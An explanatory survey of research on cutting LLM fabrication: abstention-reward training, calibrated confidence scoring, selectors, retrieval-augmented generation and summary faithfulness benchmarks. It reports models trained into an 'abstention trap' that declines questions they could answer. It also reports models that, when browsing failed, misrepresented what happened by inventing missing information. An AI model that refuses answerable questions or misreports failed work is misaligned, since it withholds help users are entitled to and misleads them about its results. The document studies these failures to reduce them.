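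A model can lose right answers by abstaining without being too cautious. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest checking what share of the declined questions the model would have got right. That share should be below the confidence threshold. In the example above, the model declines 60 questions at a threshold of 75% and would have got 30 of them (50%) right, so its caution is justified.

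### Scoring right answers, abstentions and errors separately

Wei and colleagues got much better results with reinforcement learning. Their method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which researchers call a ternary reward. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

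Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the ternary reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. In a group with one right answer and one abstention, the abstention has the negative advantage. The ternary reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps failing and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

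The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents. Wei and colleagues trained it only on CRAG, so the other three tests measure transfer to new questions.

| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% |
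| MuSiQue (longer chains of facts) | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% |

Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost more of its right answers. Across the four tests, its false answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% on average, but its right answers also fell by nearly a fifth, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Raising the reward for abstaining makes a model more cautious. In a version of the CRAG test with documents, Wei and colleagues raised this reward from −0.5 to 0, which lowered the error rate by 7.5 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 lowered the error rate by another 3.6 points but the rate of correct answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

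### How a model can stop answering altogether

Ternary rewards can also train a model to abstain on every question. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on Natural Questions, it abstained on 83.0% of the test questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In some runs with small batches of training data, the model soon abstained every time. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from.

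They attribute this "abstention trap" to early training, when most groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group pushes the model toward abstaining.

KARL, a training method, bases the reward for abstaining on the model's group of responses to each question. If at least one response is right, the question counts as solvable and an abstention gets a reward of −1. If none is right, an abstention gets +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a simple reward for right answers, so that the model learns to answer as many as it can before it learns when to decline. With Llama 3.1 8B, false answers on Natural Questions fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, while right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%. On biomedical questions the model hadn't trained on, errors fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. On TriviaQA,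 however, right answers fell by 3.7 percentage points.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain the collapse mathematically. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores zero. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Answering gains an average of 0.6 points on the easier questions and loses 1.4 on the harder ones, so answering everything loses 0.4 points per question. If training mostly raises or lowers the model's willingness to answer across all questions at once, the model will therefore answer less. Its average reward then rises towards zero, which looks like progress, although answering only the easier half would earn an average of 0.3 points per question across the whole set.

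Once a model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If it answers with probability a, the training signal is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but about 0.01 when a is 1%. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the training signal from this penalty contains the same shrinking factor.

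Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their theorems cover simplified models, and it remains unknown whether they hold for ordinary language models. They recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding the answers with low confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

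To train a model this way, developers need a reward that it can't increase by misreporting its confidence. A scoring rule, which grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, is called proper if no other report has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A common example is the Brier score:

Brier score = (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

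Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this score with a point for a right answer:

Reward = y − (c − y)²

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, but its total reward would be zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p as the confidence earns p² on average, so the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability. Some other proper scoring rules don't have this property. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, so an answer certain to be wrong, reported with 0% confidence, would earn more.

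Wu and colleagues derived the same reward another way. They averaged the reward for answering or abstaining over every confidence threshold, from 0 to 1, that a user might have.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying passages, after removing some or all of the relevant passages from many of them. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a copy trained only to answer correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the copy. On six other datasets, the model had an accuracy of 56.2% and a calibration error of 0.21, while the copy had an accuracy of 53.9% and a calibration error of 0.46.

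This training loses almost no right answers because the model still answers every question. Right answers are lost later, when software withholds every answer with a confidence score below a threshold. The scores had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, so withholding would remove many right answers along with the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and found that its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a small model that gets most of these questions wrong can match their calibration error by always reporting low confidence.

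### Following a threshold in the prompt

Users may prefer to state the accuracy they need and let the model decide when to answer, as in the open rubrics described earlier. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to do this directly by stating a different threshold with each question and changing the penalty to match. The model learned to abstain more overall but hardly responded to the threshold.

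He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to dividing by the standard deviation in the advantage formula. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1 whether the penalty for the error is 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn that the penalties differ. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which kept the largest penalties from destabilising training.

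Their version of Qwen3-4B did adjust to the requested accuracy. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still about 9 points below the 90% target.

The model did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned set of obscure factual questions. Accuracy among its answers fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 points for a copy trained only to answer correctly. The model had learned to answer fewer of these questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. Under a score that penalises errors according to the threshold, it did better than the other copy but worse than a model that never answers.

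Terven and colleagues also left out the division, but their model's answer rate on trivia questions fell by only 2 percentage points when they raised the threshold from 65% to 85%. They trained on 504 questions, while He and colleagues used 30,000, so the smaller training set may explain part of the difference.

### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared this kind of reinforcement learning with a selector, a second component that decides whether to release the model's answer. To train it, they had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and labelled every answer right or wrong. The selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, learned to predict these labels from the question and answer.

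The table shows results per 100 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The confidence filter is the P(True) system described earlier.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Original model with confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
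| Original model with trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector released far more correct answers than the confidence filter, with about the same number of errors. Training it took less time than reinforcement learning, at 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for twelve. The reinforcement learning results varied too much to show whether any of the changes to the training method helped.

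But the selector didn't transfer well. On NQ-Open, it released only 9.5% of the answers, and the grader marked 43.0% of those wrong, so it still scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers. Correcting the grading mistakes that a human reviewer found did not raise its score above zero.

A developer who wants a guarantee can choose the threshold by conformal abstention, which limits the probability of releasing a wrong answer. In one standard form, the developer runs the system on n questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

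(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 questions and a limit α of 5%, the system may release at most 24 wrong answers. The chance of a false answer to a new question is then at most 5% on average. Terven and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes new questions come from the same source as the old ones, and that it limits errors as a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. A system that answers only 10% of questions could therefore meet a 5% limit even if half of its answers were wrong.

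### Has any system cut errors without losing right answers?

KARL did so on Natural Questions, but only compared with the original Llama model. Any training on these questions could teach the model to answer more of them, so a copy trained only to answer correctly is a fairer baseline. The table shows both comparisons.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | Trained only to be right | Trained to abstain as well |
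|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (TruthRL) | 40.1% right, 44.5% wrong | 42.8% right, 57.2% wrong | 38.7% right, 16.3% wrong |
| Natural Questions (KARL) | 38.7% right, 55.3% wrong | 56.3% right, 43.7% wrong | 42.7% right, 16.7% wrong |
| Biomedical questions (KARL) | 55.8% right, 43.9% wrong | 66.0% right, 34.0% wrong | 57.7% right, 9.5% wrong |

By this comparison, KARL reduced errors on Natural Questions by 27.0 percentage points but also reduced right answers by 13.6 points. TruthRL reduced errors on CRAG by 40.9 points and right answers by only 4.1. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses.

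He and colleagues tested a single trained model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Raising a low accuracy target removed many wrong answers while hardly changing the share of right ones. At higher targets, the model also gave fewer right answers. They chose these problems partly because mistakes on factual questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less information for deciding whether to answer.

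Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer false answers on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro and about as many correct ones. The scores don't show whether the drop in false answers came from training the model to abstain or from other changes between the two releases.

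## How does retrieval reduce fabrication, and by how much?

Giving a model documents to answer from usually reduces its errors, but by how much depends on the questions. In recent tests that asked the same model the same questions with and without web search, search typically removed between a quarter and nine tenths of the errors. It helped most with facts about particular people and least with general topics that models already know well. The number of errors left also depends on what the model does when the search fails.

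### From a collection of documents to an answer

The simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches once, before the model starts to answer:

1. The developer splits the documents into short passages.
2. Software builds an index of the passages, by keyword or by meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the software searches the index and ranks the passages by how well they match.
4. It places the best few in the prompt, together with the question.
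5. The model writes an answer, often with an instruction to cite the passages it uses.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Several short passages can fit in one prompt, but splitting can separate a fact from its context. A passage that begins "She resigned in 1994" is of little use if her name is in the previous passage.

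A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The usual formula, BM25, gives a passage a high score if it shares words with the question, especially rare ones. This works well for names and case numbers, but a search for "heart attack" can miss a passage that uses only "myocardial infarction".

An embedding index matches by meaning. One neural network turns each passage z into a list of numbers, its embedding d(z), and another turns the question x into a list q(x) of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is high for a good match. Lewis and colleagues converted the dot products into probabilities:

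P(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

For example, suppose the question's embedding is (1, 2) and the only two passages have the embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 1). The dot products are 4 and 2, so the first passage has a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 88%.

Which index works better depends on the task. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was 44.0% accurate with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. When it checked claims against Wikipedia, its accuracy was slightly higher with BM25 (75.1%) than with embeddings (74.5%), perhaps because such claims usually name the people and places they are about.

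The software can compute the passages' embeddings in advance, so it can search millions of passages quickly. A slower network that reads the question and a passage together can judge the match better, but Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, point out that running it on millions of documents would take far too much computation. Many systems therefore use the embeddings to pick a short list and the slower network to reorder it, which is called re-ranking.

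Retrieving more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them. In the claim-checking test, the top result came from a relevant Wikipedia article 71% of the time, and at least one of the top ten did 90% of the time.

A model given retrieved passages can still draw on what it learned in training when it writes its answer. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats combining these two sources of knowledge as a separate part of the method. The model also generates its citations as ordinary text, so a reference beside a sentence doesn't prove that the cited passage supports the sentence.

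### The first results

Lewis and colleagues compared their retrieval system with the language model it uses, BART, running without retrieval. Both wrote clues in the style of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues and judged the one written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the one written without it more factual in 7.1%.

Shuster and colleagues tested retrieval in chatbots, examining 100 replies from each system on topics that the training conversations had not covered. Without retrieval, 68.2% of BART's replies contained something false. The best system reduced this to 7.9% with five retrieved documents, but its rate was 19.8% with 25, so the distraction of extra text can outweigh the benefit of more documents. The evaluators worked in the laboratory that built the systems, and BART, with 400 million parameters, was tiny by current standards.

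### When the model decides what to search for

In a chatbot with web search, the model usually decides when to search and what to search for. The developer describes a search tool in the prompt. When the model writes a request in the right format, software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model can then search again, open a page or answer. Researchers call this agentic search.

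Searching more than once helps with questions that take several steps. For example, FACTS Search, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests models with a search tool, includes a question about the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A single search may return only pages about the series. An agent can first find the creator's name, then look up that person's films and compare their dates to find the answer, *Grave of the Vampire*.

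More searching doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. All the models in FACTS Search used the same search engine, and they averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, with 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast searched the most and got 67.3% right.

A basic RAG system searches for every question, but an overconfident agent may not search at all.

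### Why reading is easier than recalling

To answer from memory, a model has to reproduce a fact that may have appeared only once in its training text. If the fact is in the prompt, the model only has to find it and copy it, so the singleton bound doesn't apply. Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when they put a relevant article in the prompt.

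Documents can also be newer than the training data. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With a copy of Wikipedia from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. When the researchers swapped in a copy from 2018, without retraining the model, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly.

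The same experiment shows how much the answer depends on the collection. With the 2016 copy, the system named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Shuster and colleagues give a similar example about the footballer Thierry Henry. Without retrieval, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, a chatbot gave the correct year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco. He had held that job when its copy of Wikipedia was made, but had since left.

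### The same questions with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one of the most direct comparisons. OpenAI tested its models with and without web browsing, using prompts from two public benchmarks that call for long answers. LongFact asks about broad concepts or particular things, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. Another OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong in each condition, from the company's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

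| Prompts | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.1% |
| Particular people, places and things | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing removed 73% to 86% of the errors in biographies. On broad concepts, it removed 36% of GPT-5 Thinking's errors and 24% of o3's, but o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. One would expect this difference if search mainly supplies missing facts, because biographies are full of dates and appointments that follow no pattern, while the training text explains broad concepts repeatedly.

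The choice of model can matter more than search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which reproduces part of a report from *Nature*, lists an error rate on people and places of 1.1% for GPT-4o without browsing, compared with 5.1% for o3 with browsing. However, GPT-4o may have made safer claims, and an error rate per claim doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out details.

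These low rates don't carry over to everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong even with browsing, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI published no figure without browsing for these prompts. Its automatic grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of the claims, but OpenAI found that when they disagreed, the grader had usually identified a real error that the humans missed.

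Retrieval reduces fabrication most on short questions. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right and 40% wrong in OpenAI's test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for the same model with search. At most 4.9% of its answers were therefore wrong, which is at least 88% fewer than without search if the two tests otherwise used the same settings. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so scores on this test have little room to improve.

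HalluHard's own questions call for long answers, which leave much more room for fabrication. Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without their developers' search tools. The figures are hallucination rates, first without search, then with it.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
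| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate rose only for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be chance, since Fan and colleagues judged at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming answers for each result.

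HalluHard's rates are far higher than OpenAI's partly because its citation checks, which apply outside programming, can fail a true claim. A model without search must therefore supply the source from memory as well as the fact. Some of the improvement with search probably comes from better citations rather than more accurate claims.

On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 improved less because it cites more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models can't open from the search results, while Claude cites more encyclopaedic pages.

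Search helped less on one set of questions in FACTS Search, two-step questions that Google's researchers generated automatically from Wikipedia. Gemini models available at the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Later models probably use search much better, but we can't tell how much better from the published FACTS scores, because FACTS tests memory and search with different questions. The models in the other comparisons date from 2025, so the figures for current models may also differ.

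### Where the remaining errors come from

A system with retrieval can go wrong in two places. The search may fail to find sufficient context, meaning text with enough information to answer the question, and the model may then guess. Or the search may succeed and the model may misread what it found. If s is the share of questions with sufficient context, r the share of those that the model answers wrongly, and g the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses wrongly, then:

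Total error = s × r + (1 − s) × g

Suppose the search finds sufficient documents for 85% of questions, and the model answers 3% of those questions wrongly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest. The total error rate is 0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.60, or about 11.6%. Missing evidence accounts for 9 percentage points of that. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Errors despite sufficient documents | Wrong guesses without them | Total error |
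|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55% | 9.00% | 11.55% |
| The model never misreads a document | 0% | 9.00% | 9.00% |
| Search succeeds for 95% of questions | 2.85% | 3.00% | 5.85% |
| Wrong guesses fall from 60% to 20% | 2.55% | 3.00% | 5.55% |

In this example, teaching the model to say when the documents don't contain the answer would prevent slightly more wrong answers than eliminating two thirds of the failed searches, and many more than perfect reading would. It would also put few right answers at risk. Of the 15 points of unsupported questions, the model guesses wrong on 9, so it can guess right on at most 6.

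The balance would be different for a system that makes more errors when using retrieved passages, and HalluHard suggests that long answers often go beyond their sources. But it is realistic to expect many wrong guesses from a model that hasn't been trained to abstain. On Natural Questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, so it may have answered up to 88% wrongly.

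Training can lower this rate, at least when the failure is obvious. OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tools or made them return error codes, then counted responses that misrepresented what had happened, for example by inventing the missing information. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks. An error code is easier to recognise than a page that looks relevant but lacks the answer.

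FACTS Search shows how much abstention can affect the rate of wrong answers when models share a search engine. GPT-5 mini got 67.9% of the questions right and declined 22.5%, leaving about 10% wrong. o4-mini got 66.2% right and declined only 7.2%, leaving about 27% wrong. Of the 17-point difference in wrong answers, about 15 points correspond to GPT-5 mini's higher rate of declining and fewer than 2 to its higher accuracy.

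## Which errors remain when a model is given documents?

A model with documents can still answer wrongly because the documents lack the answer, because they contain a false one, or because the model misreports them. Relevant but incomplete documents are a particular risk because they can make a model more willing to answer without giving it the facts it needs. In a large summarisation test in late 2025, the best model wrote summaries that were unfaithful to the source 3.3% of the time, and several leading reasoning models did so more than 10% of the time.

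### Documents that lack the answer

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that lists the usual causes of the error is relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. If the search finds nothing better, the model should say that it couldn't find the answer.

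*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer to the question. The model may need to combine several statements, but it may not fill gaps between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the documents add that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Documents are also insufficient if they contradict one another and don't resolve the contradiction.

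A system can apply this definition while answering a user, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels people gave to 115 pairs of questions and documents. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label larger sets of questions. It rated the documents sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, whose sources people had chosen, but for 44.6% of those in MuSiQue, where each question combines two to four facts.

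According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any documents and to 66.1% when its documents didn't contain enough information to answer. The first figure appears to cover all the questions, and the second only those with insufficient documents. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not explain the whole increase. Other models abstained less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer.

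Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that even incorrect hints raised a model's estimate of its chance of success. Partial knowledge in a model's memory can have a similar effect. The Decoder reports that in the HalluHard tests, models tended to answer incorrectly when they had only fragments of knowledge about a topic, and were more likely to admit ignorance when the topic was completely unknown to them.

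The table shows results for the 115 questions that people had labelled. The models abstained on the rest.

| Model | Right, sufficient documents | Wrong, sufficient documents | Right, insufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
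| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 34.6% |

The documents were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. Claude made 2 errors on the first group and 19 on the second, while GPT-4o made 8 in each group. Better search would have helped Claude much more than GPT-4o, although these numbers are small.

A developer could make the system decline whenever the documents are insufficient, but this would lose many right answers. On the three larger sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases, the model had learned the missing fact in training, or it combined one step from the documents with another learned in training.

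Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its answer. When the system withheld the riskiest answers, up to 10 percentage points more of the remaining answers were correct than with confidence alone. The label made no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue.

Fine-tuning worked less well. Mistral 7B was trained on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with the answers to 400 that had insufficient documents replaced by "I don't know". On new questions, its abstention rate then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The 1,600 examples that taught it to answer probably outweighed the 400 that taught it to abstain.

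Another remedy is re-ranking the search results. Google has added a re-ranker to its commercial retrieval software, and Rashtchian and Juan report that it makes answers more accurate, though they give no figure. But the re-ranker sorts passages by relevance, so it would probably still place the passage about the causes of error 404 near the top, since that passage is highly relevant.

Some newer models rarely invent an answer when a document lacks one. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a measurement that was missing from a long document. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. GPT-5.5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer in AA-Omniscience, so a model that often guesses from memory may still rarely invent what a document says. It is also easier to notice that one named figure is missing than that a passage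 answers a slightly different question.

### Documents that contain a false answer

Documents can be sufficient and still contain errors. The definition of sufficiency requires only that they support a plausible answer, because a system judging them while it answers has no reference answer to compare them with. A page that gives the wrong year for a treaty therefore passes a sufficiency check.

The model may have learned the correct year in training, so its answer could follow either the page or its memory. Researchers study this by creating such conflicts themselves. According to Joren and colleagues, Xie and colleagues did so in 2024 by either replacing a name in a passage with a wrong one or having a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong name. The model's answer shows whether it followed the passage, by giving the wrong name, or its memory, by giving the original.

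Changing a name in an existing passage doesn't test quite the same thing as writing a new passage. Suppose someone changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in a passage that calls the city the capital of France and the home of the Eiffel Tower. The remaining details point to Paris, so a model that answers "Paris" may be basing its answer on the passage. A new passage written to support Lyon would contain no such clues.

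In their test with political leaders, Lewis and colleagues changed the whole document collection instead of one fact, and their system's answers mostly matched whichever copy of Wikipedia it had. But the system's language model was small and may have stored information about few of these leaders, so the documents may have had little to override.

Neither source deserves to win every time. Suppose a document is right about a certain kind of fact with probability d and the model's memory with probability m, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, then:

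Chance that the document is right = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

Suppose a model's documents are right 95% of the time, its memory is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree and one of them is right, it is the document 93% of the time, so the model should follow the document. For famous facts that the model remembers correctly 99% of the time, the figure falls to 16%, and the model should use its memory. The document's age also matters. A new page is a better guide than memory to who holds an office, but an old page can be worse, as when a chatbot called Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco.

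To choose well, a model needs a good estimate of m, the reliability of its own memory on this kind of question, but the experiments on self-knowledge show that models often overestimate it. The right choice also depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, even if it makes a false claim, such as that water has a smell.

A sufficiency check should label contradictory documents insufficient, so when a search returns both a true and a false account, the system can search again, report the disagreement or abstain. If the search returns only the false account, the check has no contradiction to detect. When Joren and colleagues examined answers marked wrong despite sufficient documents, they also found cases where the test's reference answer conflicted with the document. A model could therefore lose credit for reporting its source correctly.

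### When memory overrides evidence in the prompt

Even when the evidence in the prompt is correct, a familiar association can lead the model to an answer that the evidence doesn't support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this with pairs of similar scientists. Each question had a biographical paragraph that broadly fitted both scientists, then one fact that ruled out one of them. The models had no search tools and had to choose the scientist who matched the full description.

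In the version that gave only the two names as options, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. The models often answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge.

A second set of 500 questions used everyday situations in which the obvious choice breaks a practical constraint. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. DeepSeek got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

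The paper explains the errors with a statistical model of how a prompt leads to an answer. The prompt z activates several possible cues k, each linked to tasks t, and the answer y is a weighted mixture of what they suggest:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

If one association was much more common than the other in the pretraining text, it can outweigh the one that the prompt supports. To derive this, the researchers assume that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change their relative weights. Taken literally, this means a model would ignore the decisive fact. The best models' error rate of 2.5% shows that they usually use it, so the assumption describes the failures better than it describes normal reading. The cues and tasks are also abstractions, and no one has located them as components inside a network.

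These tests used short prompts written to elicit errors. In a long retrieved document, the statement that matters is one among hundreds, and the model may have been trained on many other texts about the same subject. The same competition between the document and the training texts could therefore explain some of the errors in summaries, although the experiment didn't test that.

### Errors in summaries of good documents

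Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that ranks models on how well they summarise texts. The two texts it has published as samples show how easily a summary can go wrong.

- **Invented detail.** In one text, the writer describes a first panic attack in a dorm room at the age of 19. A summary that blamed it on exams would be plausible but unsupported.
- **Merged facts.** The same text says that two to three percent of Americans have panic disorder and 18.1% have some anxiety disorder. A summary could attach the second figure to the first condition.
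- **Lost qualification.** The other text, a technical manual, explains that two pins select the Ethernet mode of a device when it starts up in a certain way. Without that condition, the sentence is false.

The leaderboard's revised version, from late 2025, has more than 7,700 articles, compared with 1,000 in the old one. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Each model must summarise them using only the information they contain, without inferring anything. A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

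Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and for complex ones such as the manual.

These results suggest that reasoning models summarise less faithfully. This may be because a model trained to draw conclusions also draws them when told not to. Longer summaries might contribute too, because they contain more claims that could be wrong.

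Other tests don't show the same pattern. FACTS Grounding, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gives a model a document and a request that calls for a long answer, and tells it to use only the document. In December 2025, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.6%, while GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, scored 45.6%. But two other reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had the lowest scores, at 36.2% and 29.3%. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gave GPT-5 a perfect 100 for faithfulness, both in its thinking mode and when the software decides how long to reason, but that measure includes following the user's instructions, so it isn't directly comparable. On this evidence, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

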